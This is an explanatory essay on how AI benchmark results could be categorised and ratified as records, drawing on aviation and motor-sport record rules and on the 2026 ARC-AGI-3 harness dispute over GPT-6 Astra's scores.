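# Categories, Ratification and Rule Changes for AI Capability Records

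## What an AI capability record is and what record bodies do

An AI capability record is the best result by an AI system on a defined task, within a defined category, that a responsible body has checked and formally accepted. The idea comes from sport, where athletics and aviation federations have kept records for over a century and have had to decide which performances belong in the same list and what evidence a claimant must provide. AI has many high scores but few records in this sense. Usually a developer or testing organisation publishes a score, and other people repeat it as a new best without stating the conditions under which it was achieved.

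In 2026, many reports compared two AI scores that came from different test setups. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize uses to test AI systems, and the reports set that figure against the 7.8% of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that Astra had played through software that used OpenAI's own features, while Sol had played through a plain version that ARC Prize applies to every developer's models. It also admitted that the technology site's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the plain version, Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That is still far above 7.8%, so Astra's lead was real, but readers could not have worked out its size from the headline.

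### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems, consisting of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers have used benchmarks to guide their work for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 speech-to-text benchmark on which the most advanced AI of the day could not beat simple statistical methods, a result that helped cut off funding for years. In 2012, a neural network's victory on the image-classification benchmark ImageNet revived funding and interest.

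A benchmark score depends on more than the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds. It also depends on the harness (also called scaffolding), the software that sends the model inputs, collects its answers, manages its memory and context, and carries out its actions. The system may also have tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Every attempt uses compute, meaning processing work, which evaluators often count in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes. Companies usually charge by the million tokens, so a token count is easy to convert into a cost.

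The harness matters most when the system under test is an agent, because what an agent can do, and what information it retains an hour into a task, depends partly on the harness. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), defines an agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously, using tools, making decisions in a loop, and determining its own approach to the task.

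*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives some idea of how much these parts can change a score. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test with only 198 questions and a simple setup. Four popular testing programs word its instructions differently and, between them, use three different default settings for the randomness of the model's answers, but these differences had no statistically detectable effect on the one model that Epoch AI tried. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair faults in real software, switching the harness alone changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Those are 2025 models, but the gap between Astra's two scores suggests that the effect persists.

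The route by which an evaluator reaches the model can matter as well. People who test open models, whose weights anyone can download, often rent access from a hosting company. Epoch AI found hosts that returned empty or cut-off answers. One host never received the correct setting for how hard the model should reason, so all three effort levels produced the same performance. (Epoch AI calls the harness the biggest influence on scores in one place and the hosting company in another. Both are probably right, the harness for agents and the host for open models.)

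Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, which can include public test sets. When a benchmark's contents end up in the training data, which is called contamination, the model may be able to recall answers that it should have had to work out. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that most popular benchmarks rely on a public test set that never changes after publication, which exposes them to contamination.

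The usual defence is a private test set, whose items the benchmark's owner withholds from the public so that nobody can train or tune a system on them. But to test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the company's servers. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* therefore distinguishes a fully private set, open to a small number of trusted parties, from a "semi-private" set sent to AI companies under agreements not to retain the data. ARC Prize accepts that the semi-private set may leak a little over time, which is partly why it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. So 80% on a public set is a weaker claim than 80% on a private one, even if the harness, tools and compute were identical.

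### Measurement, ranking and record

A measurement is the result of running one system once on one benchmark under specific conditions. No one has to approve it. Repeated runs of the same system often give slightly different scores, so evaluators commonly run GPQA-Diamond between 8 and 32 times and take the average, according to Epoch AI. ARC Prize, whose tests cost far more, reports a single run.

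A ranking orders measurements as they stand today. It usually takes the form of a leaderboard, which Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, describe as a continually updated ranking of model scores. Some leaderboards use fixed tests, while others, known as arenas, collect people's votes on which model's output they prefer. On either kind, a model that hasn't changed can lose its place because a stronger competitor arrives or the operator revises the method. *The Trust Paradox* cites work in which removing a tiny fraction of the votes changed the leader, and other work in which a new formula for turning votes into ratings reordered the models using the same data. Operators may also remove entries. ARC Prize's policy allows it to take old models off its list, which is reasonable for a guide to current systems but would be strange for a record book.

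A record is a status that a body gives to a particular performance. The 2026 Sporting Code of the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), the world federation for air sports, defines an international record as "the best performance certified by the FAI" in one of its classes, sub-classes, categories or groups (FAI, 2026). The class limits the comparison, so a balloon's altitude is not compared with an aeroplane's. A better flight that never went through the FAI's certification process is not a record, even if many people witnessed it.

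An AI capability record needs a category and ratification as well as a high number. Ratification is the responsible body's formal acceptance of a claim after checking the claim file, the evidence submitted by the claimant. A record then stands until somebody beats it or the body withdraws it. Each category can have its own record. ARC Prize already treats its harnesses somewhat like categories. It called both of Astra's scores state of the art, and it now reports the two conditions under separate labels.

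The comparison with aviation is weaker in one respect, because an altitude record has no fixed maximum, whereas a benchmark score normally stops at 100%. AI systems have been approaching that limit quickly. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker estimates that most benchmarks stay useful for only months, and really good ones for a year or two. A record body for AI should expect many of its lists to close early because nobody can meaningfully improve on the last entry, and it would have to open new lists faster than any sports federation has to.

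A record also does not establish whether the test measures the concept that its makers say it measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats this as a separate matter, called construct validity. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A body could ratify such a score with complete confidence without having a view on whether the system had reached AGI.

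### The jobs of a record body

The FAI's code distinguishes verification from validation, two words used interchangeably in ordinary English. Verification means assembling and checking the evidence for a performance, and validation means officially approving the performance. Even thorough verification can end in a refusal, for instance when the evidence shows that the pilot broke a rule.

The separation also lets different people do the two jobs. In aviation, official observers and a national organisation certify what happened and put the file together, and the FAI then accepts or refuses it. AI has no settled terms for these two jobs. In August 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, was still asking the public how it should define "verification" and "validation" for AI. ARC Prize's label "Verified" covers both jobs, since ARC Prize runs the test and also decides whether the result goes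 on the list. That arrangement is quick and gives ARC Prize direct knowledge of the test conditions. Its weakness is that no outsider routinely checks each result before it counts. An academic panel reviews the testing policy, but not every score.

Taken as a whole, the work of a record body comes to five jobs, which the FAI divides among several offices:

1. Define the categories. The FAI's general code lists 17 classes, from free balloons to unmanned aircraft, and specialist commissions subdivide them.
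2. Set the conditions. The commissions decide how people must measure things like altitude, time and mass, and by how much a new performance must exceed the standing record.
3. Check claims. The FAI can ask a claimant's national organisation for more evidence, and it has to explain any refusal in writing.
4. Hear disputes. National organisations can protest a decision and then appeal to a tribunal whose three members are independent of the parties.
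5. Keep the list. The FAI announces claims when they arrive and records when it has certified them, so that the next claimant knows what there is to beat.

A record body can do all of these jobs without producing any performances itself, as long as it can trust the evidence. AI evaluation has mostly developed the other way round, through organisations that are good at running tests and have taken on some of these jobs as the need arose.

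### Who does this work for AI

ARC Prize, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, comes closest to doing everything a record body does, though only for its own benchmarks. It sets the conditions, tests selected models itself, lists lightly reviewed outside submissions on a separate Community Leaderboard, and can investigate and remove a result. METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and has written an example protocol for agent tests that the International Network refers other evaluators to. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and gathers other results from official leaderboards and primary sources into a searchable hub. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a set of benchmarks on new models and combines the scores into an index. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the MLPerf tests, which measure how fast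 computer systems train and run AI models and have separate divisions for stricter and looser conditions.

Government institutes have so far contributed more guidance than lists of results. In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, released draft voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices in the field as "only beginning to emerge". NIST is also building a voluntary testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in phases and hopes to extend it to something like hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains.

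These organisations use scores for different purposes, so they handle them differently. For its capabilities index, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and hosting company, because it wants to capture the upper end of what the model can do. That is sensible for tracking progress, but a record body would want to keep at least some of those settings separate, since a result at maximum effort may have cost many times more than the one it replaces.

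The FAI calls itself "the sole international body in control" of air sports and of aeronautical and astronautical records. No organisation has that standing in AI. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's conditions can go to another or publish its own numbers, and developers usually publish their own. Baack and colleagues collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of those, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release. The count covers press releases and company blogs but not longer technical documents, so developers may well have run more tests in common than they advertised. Still, a reader of the announcements would find no other developer's score to compare for most of the advertised benchmarks.

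Capability claims can be hard to settle even when developers use the same benchmarks. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (September 2026), Marie looked at the coding scores published during a week of major releases. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was far behind. Marie did not believe the scores settled which model was best, and complained that developers often publish such results with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling. There was no recognised body to which Meta could submit a record claim or OpenAI could object.

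## How to draw the categories

To choose its categories, a record body should first decide what people should learn from a record, then find out which variables change the result. It can fix a variable at the same value for every attempt, bound it with a limit or a range, or log it, which means that claimants can choose any value but have to write it in the claim file.

A pilot attempting the FAI's speed record over a 3-kilometre course could gain speed from a tailwind or a dive, which have little to do with the aeroplane. The FAI's aeroplane rules (2024) limit the effect of both. The pilot flies the course four times, reversing direction each time, and the average of the four speeds counts. The aeroplane may lose at most 100 metres of altitude between the start of the approach and the finish line, and may not climb more than 500 metres above the course. The FAI's general code also requires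 the claimant to report the engine's identification number and the local time of the flight, but the pilot can use any engine of the right type at any hour.

An AI evaluator has to find the important variables by experiment, changing one at a time. Going by Epoch AI's tests, it would be enough to log the wording of the instructions on GPQA-Diamond, but the harness on SWE-bench Verified matters far too much to be only logged. Other benchmarks may differ, so a ratifying body can't set one rule for all of them.

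### The FAI's class system

Specialist commissions divide the FAI's 17 classes into sub-classes, categories and groups. Class C, for aeroplanes, is divided into landplanes, seaplanes and amphibians. The FAI splits each of these into 23 weight bands, from under 300 kilograms to 500 tonnes and over. It then adds seven engine groups: internal combustion, turboprop, jet, rocket, scramjet, electric and mixed. A landplane weighing between 1,750 and 3,000 kilograms belongs to C-1d, and if it has a jet engine it competes only with other jets in that band.

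The FAI uses "category" more narrowly. Its rotorcraft rules (FAI, 2023) have two categories, general and feminine, and the feminine one requires everyone on board to be female. In the wider sense, a category is a set of conditions within which a body compares results, so every full path down the tree is a category.

Above its narrower categories, the FAI keeps four absolute records for aeroplanes: altitude, distance, speed and greatest payload. These are open to every aeroplane, whatever its weight or engine, so a reader can find out how high any aeroplane has flown without searching through the weight bands.

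A boundary is useful only if officials can tell which side of it an entry is on. The FAI gives the example of an aircraft whose measured weight is 50 kilograms below the next band, on a scale accurate to within 75 kilograms. Officials cannot classify that aircraft with confidence, so the crew must remove some fuel or find a better scale. A body that limits AI runs to $100 would have the same problem with a run roughly estimated to cost $98.

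Small phrases in the definitions decide who may compete. The FAI defines a motor glider as a fixed-wing aircraft that has an engine and is "capable of sustained soaring flight without thrust" from it. Having an engine therefore doesn't rule an aircraft out, as long as it can keep soaring with the engine off. Other rules cover whether the pilot ran the engine on a particular flight.

The FAI classifies an aeroplane with more than one type of engine by the engines the pilot uses rather than the engines it carries. An aeroplane with both a jet and a rocket counts as a jet if the pilot flies on the jet alone and can prove that the rocket stayed off. If both engines ran, it goes into the mixed group. Officials can check a capability before take-off, but they need evidence from the whole flight to show that a pilot never used it. For fuel, the FAI makes this easier by having an official observer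 seal the tanks, and any in-flight refuelling equipment, before the aircraft leaves the ground. Similarly, an AI evaluator can disconnect a web browser beforehand or search the logs afterwards to confirm that the agent never opened it, and disconnecting it is usually safer.

An aircraft in the human-powered class must take off and stay up using only the muscular energy of the people on board. It may not carry any apparatus that could receive energy during the flight, but it may carry apparatus to store muscular energy after take-off. Read literally, these provisions conflict, since a spring that the pilot winds in the air is receiving energy. The FAI must mean energy from outside, such as sunlight. The words "after take-off" seem to be there to stop a pilot from pedalling for an hour on the runway and then flying on the stored energy, even though all of it would have come from human muscles.

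The rule restricts where the energy comes from and when the crew collects it, and an AI category needs to restrict information in the same two ways. Notes that an agent writes during an attempt are like energy stored in flight, and most people would count them as part of the performance. Notes from a hundred earlier attempts at the same tasks are more like the spring wound on the runway. A rule that allowed "memory" without further restriction would allow both.

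Rules about energy also vary with the purpose of the category. Solar panels would disqualify a human-powered aircraft, but the FAI's aeroplane rules allow them and don't treat them as refuelling equipment. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), the world federation for motor sport, has a solar group for land speed records. Its *2026 Appendix D Regulations for Land Speed Record Attempts* (2026) require vehicles in that group to use solar power and forbid storing any of it on board. Each of these rules keeps other sources of power from overwhelming the one the category is meant for.

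### Machines that fit no class

People define categories with particular machines in mind, and eventually someone builds one that doesn't fit. The FAI has dealt with this at several levels of its classification. Jet packs have their own class, which the FAI restricts to propulsion devices that one person wears or carries and that can take off and land vertically under power. Unmanned aircraft, which carry no human and are controlled mostly by an onboard flight system, also have a separate class, so a drone's altitude record never displaces a pilot's.

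Electric aeroplanes, by contrast, remained in Class C and received an engine group. That was probably the better choice, because an electric aeroplane flies much like any other. A commission that introduces a new type of record must also send the FAI a worked example of how to calculate the performance. AI evaluators could copy that rule with almost no effort, and it would expose many vague categories before anyone entered them.

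(The FAI does make mistakes. In its 2024 aeroplane rules, the FAI defines a seaplane as an aeroplane that runs solely on electric motors and does not mention water. This is surely an editing slip, but a literal-minded official would have to throw every petrol-engined seaplane out of the seaplane sub-class.)

Motor sport had much more trouble with the jet car. In a record attempt on 5 August 1963, the American driver Craig Breedlove averaged 407.4 mph over a mile at the Bonneville Salt Flats in Utah, according to the enthusiast page *Spirit of America*. The existing car record was 394.2 mph. Breedlove's vehicle, also called *Spirit of America*, had three wheels, and its jet engine pushed it without turning any of them.

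The FIA refused to recognise the run because, as the motoring site Revivaler explains, it required a car to have four wheels and to drive through them. The FIA's *Code Sportif International et Annexes* (1958) had also barred vehicles with propellers or rockets from its records "until further notice" (in French), but it did not name jets, and the FIA even offered special records for turbine vehicles. The requirement to drive through the wheels clearly excluded Breedlove's car, while a list of forbidden engines would have left room for argument.

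Breedlove had arranged for the motorcycle federation, the FIM, to sanction the attempt instead. Parkhurst (1963), in the motorcycle magazine column *Cycle Round Up*, described *Spirit of America* as "a car to some, motorcycle to others, airplane without wings to me". It did not fit the FIM's rules well either. The Classic MotorCycle's *The way we were* notes that the FIM's solo and sidecar records were for vehicles with one driving wheel, and *Spirit of America* had none. The FIM created a new Group D for jet three-wheelers.

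Revivaler and the *Spirit of America* page both report that the FIM recognised the 1963 run, while The Classic MotorCycle says the FIM hesitated over the figures until Breedlove went faster in October 1964. Either way, people began calling Breedlove the world's fastest motorcyclist. Parkhurst thought this ridiculous, and still regarded Bill Johnson's 230 mph on a Triumph in 1962 as the real motorcycle record. His view seems right to me as a matter of category design, because a motorcycle list with a jet car at the top is no use for comparing motorcycles.

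In July 1964 the British driver Donald Campbell set an official car record of 403.1 mph in a car whose turbine drove all four wheels, according to Revivaler. Breedlove had driven faster the year before. Both results were useful, but the FIA's list could include only one.

The FIA eventually recognised both. Its *Code Sportif International et Annexes* (1969) no longer barred propellers and rockets. By then the FIA offered special records for vehicles not driven through their wheels and had added an absolute world speed record. The FIA's *Liste Générale des Records Internationaux* (1973) gave special vehicles their own category and also listed world records that applied regardless of category. Today the FIA allows jets and rockets in Category C, which it may subdivide by engine, and keeps a separate absolute record for wheel-driven cars.

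For British national records, Motorsport UK's *NCR 2026 Edition 3* (2026) still requires at least four wheels, even on vehicles whose engines do not drive them. The three-wheeled *Spirit of America* would therefore be ineligible, although its engine would be allowed.

An AI category that defines an entrant as one model in one harness could go out of date, because a team of models from different developers would not qualify. An open category can avoid this by defining only the task and the conditions for a valid result. Unusual systems can compete there until enough similar ones exist to justify a separate list.

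### Three questions for an AI category

People who look up an AI record usually want to know one of three things: which model is better under equal conditions, what the most capable configuration can do, or what they will get if they use the product. The same variable needs different treatment in each case.

| Question | Fix | Bound | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better under equal conditions? | Test items, harness, tools | Compute | Hosting company, date |
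| What is the most any configuration can do? | Test items, rules against leaked answers and undeclared human help | Nothing else | Harness, tools, compute |
| What will users get? | The public product at its normal settings | Price or waiting time | Model version, date |

Testing under equal conditions suits a buyer or researcher who wants to separate the model's performance from the effect of everything around it. Such tests are never perfectly neutral, since a harness that works well with one developer's model may be awkward for another's. A test of the most a model can do has to allow any harness, because finding a better one is part of finding out what is possible. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the first kind of test and 99.9% in the second.

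The question about users gets less attention, although motor sport has a careful procedure for it. The FIA's Category B is for cars in series production. An official supervises the selection of three cars from the assembly line and watches the running-in, which may last no more than 2,000 kilometres. The competitor then picks one of the three. This makes it hard for a manufacturer to build one exceptional car and pass it off as the ordinary model. An AI evaluator could get similar assurance by testing through an ordinary paid account that the developer cannot recognise.

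If a developer's product includes features that the standard harness leaves out, such as memory, the standard score will also understate what customers can do with it. But a score from a harness that only the developer's engineers have would overstate what customers can do.

### Where the comparison with sport breaks down

The FAI controls records "in the interests of good sportsmanship and fair competition". Sports owe this fairness to their competitors, which is why the FAI has a feminine category and other sports have bodyweight classes. These categories give people a chance against opponents with similar advantages. An AI model has no comparable interest in a fair contest. Its developer may have one, but most people who rely on the result are not competing.

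A safety evaluator, for example, may want to know whether a system could help someone carry out a cyberattack. An attacker will not keep to the standard harness or compute limit. If the evaluator tests only under conditions that are fair to every developer, the result may be well below what the attacker could achieve, and that capability would be missing from the record.

The jet car shows how large such a gap can become. According to Time's *A History of the Land Speed Record*, Breedlove reached 468.72 mph in October 1964, about 66 mph more than Campbell's official car record of that July. The FIA had applied its own rules correctly, but anyone who took Campbell's figure as the limit for land vehicles would have been badly wrong.

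A body can answer most of the objection by publishing both a restricted and an open record, as the FIA now does. The restricted record does no harm to a safety evaluator who can also see the open one. A large gap between the two means that the model's performance depends heavily on its surroundings, so someone may soon find better ones.

Part of the objection still holds, because an open record shows only the best result anyone has submitted. In sport, that is usually close to the best anyone has achieved, since athletes want the credit. But a developer whose model is good at something dangerous may prefer a low score, or no score, if a high one would bring regulation. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore have to search for strong configurations themselves rather than wait for developers to submit claims, and even then they can establish only a lower bound on what a system can do.

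### Too many lists

Every distinction that seems worth making multiplies the number of lists. With three types of harness, three levels of tool access and four compute classes, one benchmark has 36 categories (3 × 3 × 4), and ten benchmarks would have 360.

Suppose a benchmark receives 20 claims in its first year and they fall into the 36 lists at random. The expected number of empty lists is 36 × (35/36)^20, or about 20. Another 12 or so would have a single entry, which leaves about four lists with two or more. Real claims would probably cluster in the categories that make results look best, so even more lists would be empty. Even 20 claims may be too many to expect, because most of the benchmarks that developers advertised in 2025 appeared in only one developer's announcements.

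Empty lists would also let a developer with a mediocre system pick a combination that nobody had entered, submit one run and announce a record. The body could set an opening standard, a threshold that the first record has to beat, but it would then have to choose 36 sensible thresholds.

The FAI has many more categories. Three sub-classes, 23 weight bands and seven engine groups make 483 combinations for a single task such as altitude, though some, such as a 500-tonne electric amphibian, are unlikely to attract a record claim. The FAI's online list still shows Massimo Ralli's altitude of 17,315 metres, from March 1966, as the current record in a C-1d category. It is unclear from the list whether later pilots failed to beat it or didn't try. Either way, a 60-year wait for a challenger is workable in aviation but not for an AI benchmark that stays useful for a year or two.

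One remedy is to let a result count in more than one list. Under the FAI's rules, a record for altitude with a payload also counts for smaller payloads, or for none, if it beats those records by the required margin. This makes sense because a heavier load only makes the task harder. In the same way, an AI result that cost $10 could count in a $100 class and in the open category. In 1958, by contrast, the FIA let a car take the world record from its own class but not the same record in a higher class. A higher class could then have a slower record than a lower one, which confuses anyone who reads the list as a guide to what is possible. The FAI's approach is better for compute, because having less of it plainly makes a task harder. It doesn't work between two different harnesses, since neither is a stricter version of the other.

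The more important remedy is to ratify fewer categories. Most benchmarks could manage with an equal-conditions list and an open list, plus a product list where many people use the system for that kind of task. The body would still log the harness, tools and compute for every result, so readers could filter the entries. If 20 claims counted in the open category, at least that list would have real competition.

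Two logged results may differ in five ways at once, so a reader who sorts them by cost can't conclude that cost explains the difference in score. Developers may also object to disclosing so much about their methods. But logging lets the body decide later which categories to ratify, instead of ratifying 36 lists at the start. If several unrelated developers start submitting results under the same tight budget, the body can open a ratified category for them and use the logged results to help set the opening standard. If nobody does, the body has only added a few columns to a table.

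## The software around the model: one standard harness or the developer's own

A list that compares models under equal conditions needs one harness for all of them. Whoever writes it decides what a model can remember from one step to the next, how to word its instructions and what to do about a malformed answer.

In 2026, ARC-AGI-3 became the main example of how much these choices matter. The model gets no description of the game's rules or goal. On every turn, the harness sends it the current screen as text, a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, along with the available actions. The model first writes reasoning that users normally don't see, then a visible reply containing one action. The harness finds the action in the reply, passes it to the game and fetches the next screen. Even finding the action involves choices. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the harness accepts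 an action named in ordinary prose as well as one in a structured format, and it asks again if a structured reply is invalid.

ARC Prize scores a model by comparing the number of actions it takes on each level with a human baseline. A score of 100% means the model finished every level in no more actions than the baseline. A model that doesn't retain what it has already tried will waste actions and lose points even if it eventually wins.

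### What the model remembers between turns

A model's weights do not change during a game, so on turn 50 the only information it has about the first 49 turns is what the harness resends. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what ARC Prize's official harness sent in July 2026 and what OpenAI's own version sent instead.

| Material from earlier turns | ARC Prize's official harness | OpenAI's harness |
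|---|---|---|
| Screens, actions and visible notes | Kept up to 175,000 characters, then the oldest dropped | Kept up to 175,000 tokens, then summarised |
| Private reasoning | Discarded after every action | Kept, then summarised with the rest |

OpenAI calls the first of its two settings retained reasoning and the second compaction. Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary and continues from there. The two limits are closer than they look because OpenAI's models use about one token per character for these grids.

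A full screen has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters can hold at most about 42 screens. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, once spent about 490 actions on a single level. A model taking that many actions would have lost its earliest screens long before the end, and would never have had access to its earlier reasoning, except for what it had written in its visible replies.

### OpenAI's result in July

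OpenAI looked into the harness because it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%. Sol had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, yet it could barely play these puzzle games. When OpenAI's researchers read Sol's attempts, they saw that the model thought for a long time before each action and made little progress. They concluded that it was working out the game from scratch every turn.

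With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI reports only one score for the two settings together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison is flawed because Sol played the public games in OpenAI's harness, while Opus 5 played the semi-private games in the official one. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held in OpenAI's harness, Sol's 38.3% would fall to about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's score. This estimate is crude, but it is enough to make the headline doubtful.

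(ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. In June it said that it had designed the public games to be easier, and its current policy describes them as harder. Sol and Opus 4.8 both did better on the public ones.)

François Chollet of ARC Prize accepted much of OpenAI's point. In a reply quoted by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that the developer offers to every customer and did not build for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted that this creates "a potential parity issue", since each company's settings differ, but thought it tolerable as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

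### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra in September

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with both the official harness, by then called the "Standard harness", and the version with retained reasoning and compaction, called the "Provider Adapter". ARC Prize ran each at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
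|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column, and they come from different effort levels. Effort hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter but mattered a great deal with the Standard harness, probably because a model that loses its reasoning has to redo it every turn, and more effort lets it redo more.

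Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning in the Standard harness. With private reasoning switched off, the model may reason in its visible reply, which this harness keeps. At low effort, it may do the same reasoning privately and then lose it. ARC Prize publishes replays of its runs, so somebody could check this explanation.

On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved both ways, the Provider Adapter also took less than a third of the time and used 49% fewer tokens.

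Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compared, came from different harnesses as well as different models. Separating the two effects requires a score for each model with each harness, and ARC Prize's results are missing one of those four scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Missing |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points in the Standard harness. In the Provider Adapter, the gap is about 78 points if Sol would score about 22% with its reasoning kept, as the rough estimate above suggests. Because the effect of a harness depends on the model it runs, it would also be wrong to credit the new model with 54.9 points and the harness with the other 37.2.

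The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" but does not name the harness.

### Whether the Standard harness stayed the same

The comparison of 62.7% with 7.8% is fair only if ARC Prize ran Astra and Sol on the same Standard harness. It probably did, but its documents don't confirm this. OpenAI's account in July and ARC Prize's in September describe the same basic design, in which the model loses its private reasoning and keeps its visible notes. ARC Prize later wrote that the model can carry notes "throughout the environment". This could mean that notes now remain when the harness drops old screens, or only that the model can keep copying them out.

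ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) has no entry after 14 April, when ARC Prize changed the human baseline and replaced 15 games with new versions. It omits a change that ARC Prize certainly made to the harness on or shortly before 1 June, so there may be other harness changes that it doesn't list.

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that change. The original instructions only implied that the model's replies would stay in the conversation. Other models wrote out their reasoning in their replies anyway, but OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models often returned only an action such as "ACTION1", so they had no notes to carry forward. ARC Prize rewrote the instructions to state this explicitly. It kept the old scores for the six models it had already tested because re-running them would have cost about $40,000.

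Sol and Astra both came after the rewrite, so it affects comparisons with earlier models but not the comparison between the two. GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.4%, was probably among the six. If so, part of Sol's improvement over it came from a clearer prompt.

ARC Prize does not appear to have re-run older models with the Provider Adapter either. Its *Results* list, which runs to 20 November, still gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Opus 5. GPT-6 appears in the same ARC-AGI-3 column with 99.95%, and the list has no harness labels, so anyone who compares scores in that column will make the same mistake as the September headlines. ARC Prize had promised to label the two conditions clearly, and it does define both in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

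### The argument for a minimal harness

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that treats every developer alike. If each company uses its own software for managing memory, a higher score may come from the software rather than the model. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve these games using only its own notes, so a model that needs extra help has a real weakness.

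The better argument for a record body is that, in the Standard harness, everything a model carries from one turn to the next is text that an official can read. ARC Prize could see from Astra's notes that the model had invented its own shorthand for the games. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" was part of a plan for moving coloured mechanisms. The Provider Adapter passes along reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. A claim file from a Provider Adapter run would lack that reasoning, and the official would have to trust the developer's account of it.

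The Standard harness may also keep the benchmark useful for longer. By November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97% on ARC Prize's list. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 100% came with a provider adapter. If the other two also used adapters, scores with adapters have almost no room left to rise, while the best Standard score in September was 37 points below the maximum.

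### The argument for the developer's settings

OpenAI replies that a test should use the settings that people use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a conversation, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both work that way. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions OpenAI didn't train it for, yet the result is presented as the model's ability.

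The June rewrite supports OpenAI's position. The same neutral instructions had produced useful notes from some companies' models and none from others, which ARC Prize neither intended nor noticed immediately. The Decoder also reports a disagreement about whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the harness was not neutral even in the interface features it gave each company's models.

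ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to give humans and AI systems exactly the same procedure. But human players remember from one button press to the next why they made a move and what they expected to happen. In this respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness is.

OpenAI's argument has weak points too. OpenAI advises programmers to stop using its older interface, Chat Completions, which suggests that some still use it, and the Standard score may be a better guide for them. OpenAI also looked for a fault in the harness because the score was embarrassing. Developers have much less reason to investigate a setting that makes their model look good, so their corrections will tend to raise scores.

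On balance, OpenAI was right about what Sol's 7.8% meant. The Standard harness tests both how well a model learns a game and how well it takes notes. Note-taking is a real ability, and Astra is much better at it than Sol, but someone who read 7.8% as a measure of learning alone would have badly underrated Sol. ARC Prize's decision to report both results deals with this, as long as the numbers are always quoted with their labels.

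Chollet's test for acceptable settings is hard to apply. A company could tune its summarising software on the 25 public games and then release it to every customer, and nobody outside the company could tell why its engineers had built it. Release dates would help a little, since a feature that customers had before ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026 is unlikely to target it.

### Harnesses that outsiders build

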